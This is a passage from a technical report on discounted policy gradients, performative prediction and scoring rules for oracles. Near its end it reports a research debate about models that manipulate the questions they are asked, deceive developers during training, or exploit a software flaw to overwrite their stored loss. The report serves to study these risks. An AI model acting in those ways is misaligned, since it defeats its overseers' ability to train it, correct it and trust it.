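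Nota and Thomas apply the test to a discounted version of the earlier two-step task. The policy receives a reward of 1 only if it takes the right action, a₁, in both states, s₁ and s₂. A wrong action in s₁ ends the episode. The policy chooses a₁ with probability σ(θ₁) in s₁ and σ(θ₂) in s₂, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

In s₁, choosing a₁ is worth γσ(θ₂), because the reward is one step away. In s₂, which the policy reaches with probability σ(θ₁), choosing a₁ is worth 1. The two components of the common update are therefore

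F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂)

F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

The true gradient would have a γ in the second component too. Without it, the cross derivatives disagree:

∂F₂/∂θ₁ − ∂F₁/∂θ₂ = (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

Since σ′ is always positive, this difference is positive for all parameter values and every γ below 1, so no objective has F as its gradient, even within a small region of parameter space.

We can also see the contradiction by going around a loop. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose an objective did exist. Raising σ(θ₁) by x would then have to change the objective by 0.9σ(θ₂)x, and raising σ(θ₂) by x would have to change it by σ(θ₁)x. We start with both probabilities at 0.25, raise the first to 0.75, and then raise the second to 0.75. We then lower the first back to 0.25, followed by the second. The four changes in the objective are 0.1125, 0.375, −0.3375 and −0.125, which add up to 0.025, but they would have to add up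 to zero because both probabilities are back where they started.

The theorem shows only that the update can fail to be a gradient. The update is still a gradient when γ = 1, because the two formulas coincide, and in one-step episodes, because the outer factor is always 1. The original version of the paper, Nota and Thomas (2019), made the broader claim that most policy gradient algorithms do not follow the gradient of any function. An October 2026 revision narrowed the claim and kept the counterexamples.

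The lack of an objective does no harm in this two-state task. F is the true gradient with its second component divided by γ, which amounts to a larger learning rate for θ₂. Both components are positive whenever γ is above zero, so training still approaches the best policy. Nota and Thomas mention TD(0) as another useful update that is not generally the gradient of an objective. TD(0) learns to predict returns by moving each state's prediction toward the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. If the predictor is linear and the data come from the policy under evaluation, it converges under standard assumptions to a unique point with a bounded error, but it can diverge with nonlinear predictors.

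### The source of the asymmetry

Nota and Thomas trace the asymmetry to the states that the policy visits. They prove that the common update can also be written as

F(θ) = Σₛ w(s)∇V(s)

w(s) = ρ(s) + (1 − γ) Σₜ P(sₜ = s)

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the second sum covers every step after the first. The gradient ∇V(s) is the true discounted gradient for an episode that starts in s, so a decision k steps after s has weight γᵏ in it. The weights w(s) amount to starting an extra episode, with weight 1 − γ, at every later state along the way. A decision at step 2 then has weight γ² from the real start, (1 − γ)γ from the extra start at step 1, and 1 − γ from the extra start at step 2. These add up to 1, and the same cancellation happens at every other step.

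The common update is thus a discounted gradient for a particular mixture of starting states, with the mixture held fixed. But the mixture depends on θ, because the policy affects which states come up. Differentiating component j of F with respect to θᵢ gives

Σₛ w(s) ∂²V(s)/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ + Σₛ (∂w(s)/∂θᵢ)(∂V(s)/∂θⱼ)

Swapping i and j leaves the first sum unchanged but can change the second. In the two-state task, θ₁ affects how often the policy reaches s₂ but not the value of s₂, while θ₂ affects the value of s₂ but not how often the policy reaches it. One cross term is therefore (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and the other is zero, which accounts for the whole asymmetry.

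### Training toward the worst policy

Discounting can lead to a bad, short-sighted policy even when the update works as intended. In one example from Nota and Thomas, the policy chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after two steps. At γ = ½, the later reward is worth only ½, so training approaches the policy that always takes the 1. That policy maximizes the discounted return but minimizes the undiscounted return.

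Their next example has no such excuse. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses a₁ with the same probability p = σ(θ) in every state. The discount factor is zero. Every episode passes through s₁ and s₂, and the choice in s₂ determines a final reward:

| State | Reward for a₁ | Reward for a₂ | Contribution to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1 | −1 | 2p(1 − p) |
| s₂ | −2 | 2 | −4p(1 − p) |
| After a₁ in s₂ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
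| After a₂ in s₂ | −100 | −100 | 0 |

Always choosing a₁ earns 1 − 2 + 100 = 99 in total, and always choosing a₂ earns −99. If only the first reward matters, a₁ is again better, by 1 to −1. Yet the contributions add up to

F(θ) = −2p(1 − p)

which is negative at every finite θ. Nota and Thomas prove that exact expected updates drive θ to minus infinity, provided that the step sizes add up to infinity. The limit policy always chooses a₂. The discounted return, 2p − 1, approaches −1, and the undiscounted return, 198p − 99, approaches −99. No policy of any kind could do worse on either measure.

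Both true gradients point in the opposite direction from the common update. The gradient of the discounted return is 2p(1 − p), because at γ = 0 the outer factor removes every decision after the first. The gradient of the undiscounted return is 198p(1 − p), because it includes the effect of the choice in s₂ on the final reward. The common update includes the decision in s₂ but ignores its effect on the final reward.

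The result depends on the shared parameter. With a separate parameter for each state, the same update would learn a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. That policy earns the best possible discounted return, 1, although its total reward is −97. With one parameter, the larger immediate gain in s₂ overrides the gain in s₁. Nota and Thomas argue that such sharing is not contrived, since it happens reliably when the policy cannot tell some states apart or when the policy is a neural network. Shared parameters created local optima in the previous section, but they do not here, since either true gradient would lead to the best policy from any starting point.

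A discount factor of zero is extreme. For other values of γ, the update in this task is (200γ − 2)p(1 − p), which has the wrong sign only when γ is below 0.01. With longer delays between rewards, the sign can be wrong at much higher values of γ. If the three rewards come 500 steps apart and γ = 0.99, the update is about −0.69p(1 − p), while the true discounted gradient is about 1.98p(1 − p). Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist for long tasks with discount factors of 0.99 or higher.

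### Eight published algorithms

Nota and Thomas also reviewed every policy gradient algorithm in stable-baselines, a popular software library: A3C, ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, SAC, TD3 and TRPO. For each, they read the paper and its pseudocode and examined several public implementations. All eight algorithms omit the outer discount factor from the policy update, and only one of the papers points this out.

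The A3C paper wrongly describes ∇log π times the discounted return from step t as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of that return's expected value. The ACKTR paper wrongly equates an update without the outer factor with the gradient of the discounted objective. The SAC paper acknowledges that such methods typically do not optimise the discounted objective, but says that they optimise average reward instead, citing Thomas, whose result needs an extra condition and concerns non-episodic tasks. Nota and Thomas consider three further papers misleading but not strictly wrong. The ACER paper, for instance, says that several quantities can replace one another "without introducing bias", which is true only relative to an expression that is already biased.

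The omission alone does not mean that the theorem applies to all eight algorithms. The theorem concerns the expected update, summed over an episode, when the data come from the current policy and the action values are exact. ACER, SAC and TD3 reuse stored data from earlier policies, so the state frequencies in a training batch differ from the current policy's. ACKTR preconditions its update, multiplying it by a matrix that changes its direction and scale. SAC adds an entropy term. Nota and Thomas also point out that an update can increase an objective without being its gradient.

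For each batch of data, PPO and TRPO, an earlier method with a similar design, construct a surrogate objective, a function of the new policy in which the data and value estimates stay fixed. Each surrogate has a gradient, but the data and value estimates change with the policy, so the next batch has a different surrogate. The gradients therefore need not come from a single objective for the whole training run.

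### The update as a biased gradient

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022), a later paper by one of the two researchers, interprets the common update more favourably. It sets the discounted objective aside, because that objective rarely reflects what developers want, and compares the update with the gradient of the undiscounted return.

The comparison starts from the definition of V. The expected reward at step t is the expected value of V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁). Adding this up over an episode gives

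V(s₀) + (1 − γ)[V(s₁) + V(s₂) + …]

The expected value of this sum is Σₛ w(s)V(s), with the same weights as before. So the expected undiscounted return, U(θ), equals Σₛ w(s)V(s) for any γ, even though V itself is discounted. The product rule then gives

∇U(θ) = Σₛ w(s)∇V(s) + Σₛ V(s)∇w(s)

The first term is the common update. It is a fixed-data gradient of the undiscounted return, and it omits the benefit of moving the policy toward more valuable states. The part of w that depends on θ has a factor of 1 − γ, so Nota can bound the error by a constant times 1 − γ. In the single-parameter example with the original short delays, the error is exactly 200(1 − γ)p(1 − p).

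Nota proves that training has the usual guarantee for gradient ascent on the undiscounted return if γ rises to 1 quickly enough. The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, and 1 − γ must shrink at least in proportion to the step size. With step sizes of 1/i, for example, γ could be 1 − 1/i at step i. The undiscounted return then either grows without bound or converges to a finite value with its gradient going to zero, and bounded rewards and episode lengths rule out unbounded growth.

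These conditions are demanding. Nota also assumes that ∇log π is bounded, and concedes that standard neural networks rarely satisfy this. The guarantee concerns only stationary points and, most importantly, does not cover training with a fixed γ. A discount factor close to 1 does not by itself ensure a small error, because the constant in the error bound can grow with the length of the task. When the rewards in the example come 500 steps apart, the error at γ = 0.99 is about 199p(1 − p), slightly larger than the true gradient of 198p(1 − p).

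### Why it often works

Policies with separate parameters for every state (tabular policies) avoid the worst outcome, because changing a state's weight in the update changes how fast the policy learns there, but not which action it comes to prefer, given the current action values. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2021) proves that tabular policies improve under any weighting of the states if the action values are exact. They are guaranteed to reach the optimum if and only if, for every state, the sum over training of the state's weight times the learning rate is infinite.

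Wang and colleagues show that the common update meets this condition when training can start in every state, so it converges to the best discounted return at any constant learning rate. It isn't always slower than the true gradient. When every state has a single best action, the shortfall of both methods eventually falls like 1/t. To compare their speeds, Wang and colleagues divide each state's discounted share of visits under the optimal policy by its undiscounted share, and average the result over states. The common update is faster if the average is below 1. This comparison rescales the true gradient so that its state weights add up to one.

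For other kinds of policy, the guarantees are weaker. Under smoothness and boundedness assumptions, Wang and colleagues prove that training with the common update repeatedly comes close to points where the rescaled true gradient is at most of order 1 − γ. This is consistent with the single-parameter example, where the gradient vanishes as p approaches 0 even though the policy is the worst available. Laroche and Tachet des Combes acknowledge that the example also applies to their updates when a policy cannot distinguish between states, but conjecture that neural networks are expressive enough to avoid the problem.

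Nota and Thomas leave open why methods without the outer factor work so well in practice. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) offer a partial answer in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They compared ordinary PPO with a version that restores the outer factor, on 12 combinations of a simulated walking robot and a discount factor. Ordinary PPO did better in 8 of the 12, even when they measured performance by the discounted return. In their explanation, late steps help a neural network learn useful internal features, but the restored outer factor gives those steps almost no weight.

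To test this, they built a third version with two outputs on the same network. One output controlled the robot and was trained with the outer factor. The other was trained on the part of the update that the factor removes, so late steps could affect the robot's behaviour only through the shared layers. This version improved on the corrected PPO in all eight tasks and roughly matched ordinary PPO in five of them.

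They then reversed the sign of the reward late in each episode, after the discount had fallen below 0.05. Updates from these late steps pushed the policy toward the opposite of what the discounted objective required, and ordinary PPO lost by a large margin in 10 of the 12 tasks. The omission therefore seems to help when late decisions resemble early ones and to hurt when they conflict, as they do in the counterexample. In small neural-network experiments by Wang and colleagues, the common update sometimes learned faster at lower discount factors, but the corrected update improved faster at first in some settings of a grid-navigation task.

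*Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) notes that restoring the factor directly can perform worse than the biased update, and proposes instead to keep the ordinary data and reweight them with a correction term. Wang and colleagues explain that this gives less noisy estimates than multiplying by γᵗ but requires training an additional network.

In language-model training, developers tend to set γ = 1 when each token counts as a separate action, which makes the two updates coincide. Training over several turns of interaction often uses a lower value, so the two can differ. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) treats each response as one action and uses REINFORCE with discounted returns and no outer factor. The paper calls the resulting expression an objective, which is accurate only while the sampled data stay fixed. In a game of guessing a number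 between 1 and 50, lower discount factors led the model to use fewer turns, approaching the number that binary search needs.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) train a model to write and refine code for graphics processors over four turns, with γ = 0.4. Each turn becomes a separate training sample, and its reward is the discounted sum of the current and later scores. They omit the outer factor, which would have reduced the fourth turn's weight to 0.064. The full method also normalises rewards and limits the size of policy changes, so the theorem does not apply directly. Still, the discounted return from the first turn is not the training objective, despite the low discount factor, because the model learns from its fourth attempt at full weight.

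## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The update in the previous section leaves out a discount factor but still credits an action with the rewards that follow. Ordinary training of a forecaster doesn't credit a forecast with what follows from it, even if an earlier forecast helped cause the outcomes in the data. For example, if a newspaper puts the chance of a bank run at 60 per cent, some readers may withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Economists have studied such forecasts for almost a century, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea to work by Morgenstern in 1928.

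### Performative risk

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem its modern form. Let R(θ, φ) be the expected loss of a model with parameters φ on the data produced by deploying a model with parameters θ. The performative risk of θ is R(θ, θ), the model's expected loss on the data its own deployment produces. An optimal model minimises R(θ, θ) over all θ. A model θ is stable if φ = θ minimises R(θ, φ) with θ held fixed, so retraining it on its own data gives the same model back.

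Suppose that after a forecast p, an event happens with probability

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

The loss is squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the event's probability stayed fixed at q, the expected loss would be

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

With q held fixed, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to p is 2(p − q). Substituting q = 0.3 + 0.5p then gives the fixed-data gradient, p − 0.6. Gradient descent therefore raises any forecast below 0.6, lowers any forecast above it, and settles at 0.6. At that forecast, the event has probability 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the forecast is accurate, and the expected loss is 0.24.

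Setting q = 0.3 + 0.5p before differentiating gives the performative risk instead:

0.3 − 0.1p

This falls as p rises to 1, where it is 0.2. The best forecast is therefore that the event is certain, although it then happens only 80 per cent of the time.

An inaccurate forecast can have a lower expected squared error than an accurate one if it changes the event's probability. For a forecast p and a resulting probability q, the expected error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is large when the event is hard to predict, and the second is large when the forecast is wrong. The terms are 0.24 and 0 at p = 0.6, and 0.16 and 0.04 at p = 1. The total is lower at p = 1 because the exaggerated forecast moves the event closer to certainty, which reduces the first term by more than the inaccuracy adds to the second.

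The fixed-data gradient omits the second term of the two-term formula, which here is 0.5(1 − 2p). Training stops at p = 0.6, where this term is −0.1, so the true loss still slopes downward there. Its slope is −0.1 at every p, so it has no stationary point and its minimum lies at the edge of the allowed range.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares stability and optimality to two kinds of equilibrium in games. A stable point corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, where the forecaster and the population each respond as well as possible to the other. An optimal point corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the forecaster moves first and takes the population's response into account. Optimality is harder to check. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a developer can test a model for stability by retraining it on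 the data it produces, but to test it for optimality, the developer has to compare it with every other model, each evaluated on the data that model would produce.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues study two training procedures. In repeated risk minimisation, the developer fits a model to completion, deploys it, collects new data and starts again. In the example, each round replaces p with f(p), which halves the distance to 0.6. Forecasts that start at 0 therefore go to 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525. In repeated gradient descent, the developer takes only one gradient step between deployments.

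Whether retraining converges depends on three constants. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move per unit of change in the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss in θ, and β is an upper limit on how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. They prove that each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

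εβ/γ

A change in the model shifts the data by at most ε times as much, and that shift changes the gradient by at most β times the size of the shift. The greater the curvature γ, the less the minimum moves in response. If the ratio εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable point, and the distance to it shrinks exponentially. In the example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, which gives the factor of one half.

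Their condition for repeated gradient descent is stricter. The example narrowly fails to meet it, but gradient descent still converges there. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, summarise later results that closed much of this gap by showing that gradient descent on sampled data also converges whenever the ratio is below 1. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* relates its findings on retrained language models to these theorems.

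Full retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss, which has no curvature, where retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond. Retraining failed in the same way on the linear loss from Izzo and colleagues, discussed earlier in the report. It can also fail once the ratio reaches 1. Suppose a forecast is self-defeating, with f(p) = 1 − p. Retraining from 0.2 then alternates between 0.8 and 0.2. Small gradient steps move steadily to 0.5 instead, because the fixed-data gradient is 4p − 2.

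### Stable forecasts with the highest loss

Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between any stable point and any optimal point by 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. They conclude that a stable model approximately minimises the performative risk when this bound is small. In the forecasting example the bound is 0.5, which guarantees very little because all forecasts lie between 0 and 1. The actual distance is 0.4.

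In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic show how bad a stable point can be. Their loss is

½γθ² − βzθ

and the data point z always equals εθ. The performative risk is then (½γ − εβ)θ². The only stable point is θ = 0, unless ε is exactly γ/β. If ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges to 0, but the risk has a negative coefficient and 0 is its maximum. The wider the range of allowed parameters, the larger the gap between this point and the best one.

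This loss is closely related to the squared error ½(z − θ)² of a forecast θ, discussed in the report's first section. With β = γ = 1, the two losses differ only by ½z², which doesn't contain θ, so they have the same fixed-data gradient and training takes the same steps on both. At ε = 0.75, each full retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ approaches zero. That is the best possible forecast under squared error, where the performative risk is about 0.03θ², but the worst without the ½z², where the risk is −0.25θ². The losses recorded after each deployment differ between the two runs, falling toward zero with squared error and rising toward zero without the ½z².

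Probability forecasts show the same change as their influence grows:

| Probability of the event | Forecast after training | Expected loss | Best forecast | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.25p | 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.35 | 0.239 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.6 | 0.240 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 + 0.8p | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 or 1 | 0.100 |

In the first row, training loses almost nothing. In the last row, the accurate forecast has the highest expected loss of any forecast between 0 and 1. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex when ε is at most γ/(2β), under a further condition that holds whenever the event's probability is linear in the forecast. Here that threshold corresponds to a slope of 0.5, which is the slope in the running example, so the performative risk there is a straight line.

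Strong influence does not always have this effect. If a forecast shifts an outcome up or down by a fixed multiple of the parameters, as in their model of an election margin, the performative risk under squared error is convex however strong the influence is. Gradient descent on that risk can then find the optimum, but computing the gradient requires knowing how the data respond to the forecast. Miller and colleagues propose estimating this response first and then minimising the risk calculated from the estimate.

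### Thresholds and mixtures of models

Some problems have no stable point. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event is certain to happen if the forecast is below ½ and certain not to happen otherwise. The best forecast for the resulting data is 1 if the previous forecast was below ½, and 0 if it was ½ or more, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1. There is still an optimal forecast of ½, which has a loss of ¼.

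Jumps like this occur when institutions act on cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo give the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Research there found that students' actual chance of graduating changes abruptly at the cutoff.

Even without jumps, stable points can be hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-complete when the ratio εβ/γ is only slightly above 1, even for squared error and data that respond linearly to the model. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, since bisection would find a stable forecast for a single continuous probability. They also prove that any method that learns about the problem only by refitting models to their data needs exponentially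 many refits in the worst case.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the developer deploy a mixture, a model drawn at random from several. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Their construction uses regret, a standard measure in online learning, where a learner picks a model in each round and then sees a new data point. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero, even when an opponent picks each data point after seeing the model.

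If a no-regret algorithm runs for T rounds, an equal mixture of its T models is stable up to an error of the algorithm's regret divided by T. The proof compares the mixture with any fixed model. The difference in their expected losses equals the average difference on the data that occurred, plus sampling noise with mean zero. The regret bounds the first term. The argument does not depend on how the data respond to the model, so it holds even when that response has jumps. It also extends to several forecasters who influence the same population.

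Gradient descent with shrinking steps is a no-regret algorithm for convex losses, and retraining on all past data is too if every loss has curvature. For squared error on a single probability, the bound on the average error is (1 + log T)/T, so after 1,000 rounds no single forecast could beat the mixture by more than about 0.008.

In the threshold example, a forecaster who starts at 0 and then always announces the average of past outcomes will announce 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, and so on. The forecasts approach ½, and the event happens about half the time. Here the stable mixture is also optimal, but Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that this isn't true in general. Regret compares models on the same data, so it doesn't account for how a different model would have changed the data. With f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, gradient descent still brings nearly all the mixture close to 0.5, the worst forecast.

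### Strictly proper scoring rules

If a forecast cannot affect the event, the only way to minimise expected squared error is to report the event's true probability. Many losses lack this property, and scoring rules that have it are called strictly proper. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. By convention, higher scores are better, so squared error is given a minus sign.

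Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study what happens when an oracle, an AI system that only makes predictions, trains on such a score while its predictions affect the world. They call a forecast p a fixed point if p = f(p), meaning that it is accurate once announced. Under a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. If the event's probability is held at f(p), only the forecast f(p) maximises the expected score, so p can be stable only if it equals f(p).

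Training with a stop-gradient on f(p) moves toward these points. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of forecast p when the event has probability q, and let G(p) = S(p, p). For an event that either happens or not, the derivative of S(p, q) with respect to p, evaluated at q = f(p), is

G″(p)(f(p) − p)

For squared error G″ is 2, and for the logarithmic score it is 1/(p(1 − p)). Both are positive, so training on either score moves the forecast toward the event's current probability, though at different speeds. In the running example, both end at 0.6. The optimum, however, depends on the score. It is 1 under squared error but about 0.82 under the logarithmic score, whose penalty grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty. After a forecast of 0.82, the event has a probability of about 0.71.

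Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that optimal forecasts are rarely accurate. For every strictly proper score, they construct a case where the only fixed point scores lower than some other forecast. They also prove that if the response f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth family, then with probability one no optimal forecast strictly between the extremes is a fixed point. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear responses, the average Euclidean distance between the optimal forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

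A better scoring rule can only partly fix this. With two outcomes and a known limit on the slope of f, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the optimal forecast arbitrarily accurate, but the required score weights mistakes exponentially more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper score achieves arbitrary accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that gives the loss more curvature, to bring stable and optimal points closer together. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this for forecasts because a penalised score is no longer proper and rewards misreporting even when the forecast has no influence.

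### Which procedure leads where

A developer who wants to train a forecaster on a score has several ways to do it. Treutlein and Hudson show that the choice decides between the fixed point and the optimum. In the running example, with squared error, the procedures lead to these forecasts:

| Procedure | What it uses | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Refit to the latest outcomes | The best forecast for those outcomes | 0.6 |
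| Differentiate each sampled score | The effect of p on the score, with the outcome fixed | 0.6 |
| Differentiate the expected score | The effect of p on the score and on f(p) | 1 |
| Policy gradient over sampled forecasts | The scores that different forecasts received | 1 |
| Learn a value for each forecast | The average score of each forecast | 1 |

The second and third procedures differ only in the order of two operations. If the program draws an outcome and then differentiates its score, the derivative omits the forecast's influence on the outcome. Averaging over outcomes before differentiating would include that influence, because the average contains f(p), but the program would need a formula or an estimate for f.

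The policy gradient needs no such formula. Suppose a policy announces either 0.6 or 1, with probability π for 1. The expected losses are 0.24 and 0.2. By the formula for the average REINFORCE step, the parameter behind π changes by

απ(1 − π)(0.24 − 0.2)

This is always positive, so the policy learns to announce 1. A program that records the average loss after each forecast and then picks the forecast with the lowest average would also announce 1.

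REINFORCE and the sampled-score gradient can therefore receive identical records of forecasts, outcomes and scores, yet end at different forecasts. The derivative of a sampled score measures how the score would change if the forecast were slightly different and the outcome stayed the same. REINFORCE compares the scores that different forecasts received, which already include each forecast's effect on the event. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as close to a bandit problem in which each model is an action and its performative risk is the loss, which is how policy gradient treats it.

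Treutlein and Hudson find that prediction markets also produce forecasts close to fixed points if each trader has little weight, because a trader then gains much more from being accurate than from moving the market's forecast. They also note, citing Krueger and colleagues, that choosing among training methods by their total score could undo the effect of a stop-gradient.

A stop-gradient doesn't determine which fixed point training reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, with

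f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate. Fixed-data training moves any forecast that starts below 0.6 to 0.1 and any that starts above 0.6 to 0.9. Of the three, 0.1 is the best for the bank. But a forecaster that minimised its performative risk would announce that a run was certain, because a forecast of 1 has the lowest expected squared error. That forecast brings the chance of a run to about 95 per cent and has a loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1.

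Treutlein and Hudson prefer the stop-gradient because it leads to accurate forecasts, and because the starting point and the details of training determine which accurate forecast the system reaches. The system therefore doesn't steer the world toward whatever it can predict best. This safety is limited, since training that starts at 0.7 still ends with a 90 per cent chance of a bank run. They consider an oracle safest when it predicts only things it cannot influence.

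### Partial agency

The forecaster at 0.6 reduces its loss by adjusting the forecast, but does not reduce it further by changing the event. In *Partial Agency*, Demski (2019) uses the title phrase for systems that optimise through some of their channels of influence but not others. Demski points out that people want this in forecasting, because when a belief and the world disagree, the belief should change.

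*Partial Agency* mainly concerns how the answer to one question affects the next question. Suppose a neural network answers a series of questions, and a distorted answer today would make tomorrow's question easier. The distortion adds 0.1 to today's loss and takes 0.5 off tomorrow's. This lowers the total loss by 0.4, but today's gradient reflects only the increase of 0.1. Tomorrow's gradient strengthens the parts of the network that answer the easier question, whether or not they helped make it easier.

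Demski compares the parts that only collect the benefit to parasites. The part that manipulates takes the whole penalty for doing so and may not gain enough to offset it, so training gradually weakens it. Manipulation can survive if the same part of the network happens to both manipulate and collect the benefit, but Demski considers this fragile, because other parts can learn to give the easy answer too. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by explicitly crediting earlier actions with later rewards.

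Demski's post proposes that, by default, selection does not push systems toward using every available channel. Demski had previously expected that selection of any kind would. Learning requires repeated attempts with feedback, which divides experience into episodes, and learning tends not to credit effects that cross from one episode to another. Demski does not claim that this holds for all learning algorithms, and describes the whole idea as rough intuition.

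Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, offered a more specific explanation in the comments. Learning algorithms usually treat their data points as independent draws from one distribution. In supervised learning, this means assuming that an answer doesn't affect the next question, and in reinforcement learning, that one episode doesn't affect the next. An ideal procedure would simulate the entire history of the universe many times and improve the agent according to the final result. Shah argued that any learning process inside the universe has to work with fragments of that history, so it misses some of the agent's influence.

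Demski answered that independence was a "red herring" and gave Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that combines all computable hypotheses, as a counterexample. It starts by giving simpler hypotheses more weight, then multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. It doesn't assume independent data, but Demski argued that it would not systematically learn to manipulate the data.

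For example, suppose events come in pairs and one hypothesis, the manipulator, dominates the announced forecast. It assigns a probability of only 0.5 to the actual outcome of the first event in each pair, and this distortion makes the second event easy to predict. A rival hypothesis assigns 0.8 to the first outcome, and both assign 0.99 to the second. Because both predict the second event equally well, the rival's weight relative to the manipulator's grows by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 with every pair. Even if the rival starts with a millionth of the manipulator's weight, it overtakes the manipulator within 30 pairs. The manipulator then no longer controls the forecast, and the second events stop being easy to predict.

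Shah accepted that independence does not explain every case and called it a particularly clean example. Shah still doubted that developers could use partial agency to restrain powerful systems, because a model that can reason about its situation might work out for itself the advantages of using the neglected channels.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected that a program optimising through every channel of influence may be shorter than one that ignores some channels, since ignoring a channel is mathematically odd. Learning methods that favour simple programs would then tend to produce full agents, and Hubinger expected this of Solomonoff induction in particular. Hubinger added that an agent with long-term aims might behave myopically during training, either because it discounts the future or because it is deceiving its developers.

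Demski agreed that manipulators might be common in practice if they were simpler, but argued that they would eventually lose if the learning process disfavoured them. The argument about parasites therefore concerns the limit of training. A run can stop long before that limit, while the policy is still near the wrong action, where the three-action bandit earlier in the report spent thousands of steps.

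### Behaviour that no gradient rewarded

In the same comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, agreed that gradient descent gives a model no reason to manipulate future questions, but raised a different problem. Training might produce a model that searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that goal might be a low value in the memory location where the computer stores the loss. Such a model would answer a very wide range of questions well, because good answers lower the loss. Once it understood its surroundings well enough, it might output text that exploits a flaw in the computer's software and then overwrite the stored loss, even though no earlier update would have rewarded such an attack.

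Hubinger agreed that this was possible but would be "very surprised" to see it. Hubinger expected trained models to pursue goals that are simple to state in terms of their inputs, much as evolution made animals averse to pain rather than concerned with spreading their DNA. A goal about a particular memory location requires a detailed model of the computer. Dai replied that the simpler goals would not fit diverse training data as well, so enough further training should favour the goal about the stored loss.

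Another commenter described how the problem could appear after training. A model might start out aiming for accurate answers, as intended, and later learn that accurate answers always coincide with certain contents of memory. Its goal could then shift from the answers to those contents. Demski accepted Dai's distinction and concluded that myopia may be a weaker condition than changing beliefs only to fit the world.

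The dispute was about which goals a trained model would have, and no participant offered experiments. The forecasting example at least shows why the update alone cannot answer that question. Treutlein and Hudson consider an oracle that trains only on historical data, which its forecasts cannot affect. They suggest that it may never learn to influence outcomes, because doing so would give it no advantage in training. They also warn that a model may pursue a different objective on new predictions, even if training set the right incentives.

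Such training could produce a model that outputs its estimate of the event's probability after the announcement, or one that outputs whichever forecast has the lowest expected loss. On historical data these are the same number, so both models have the same loss. If both fit the data perfectly, the expected update is zero for each. Any preference between them has to come from something else, such as the simplicity that Hubinger discussed.

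After deployment, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the first model forecasts 0.6 and the second forecasts 1. Further training on the new outcomes would correct the second model, since the fixed-data gradient at p = 1 is 0.4, which lowers the forecast. It might not correct the model in Dai's example, because that model could by then be writing its own loss.

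## Environments that respond to the policy itself

A forecaster affects the world through the forecast it announces, but a policy can also affect the world through its reputation, because people who know how it tends to behave may adjust before it acts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the developers let the car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. Careful driving looks better, because having fewer accidents outweighs the longer journeys.

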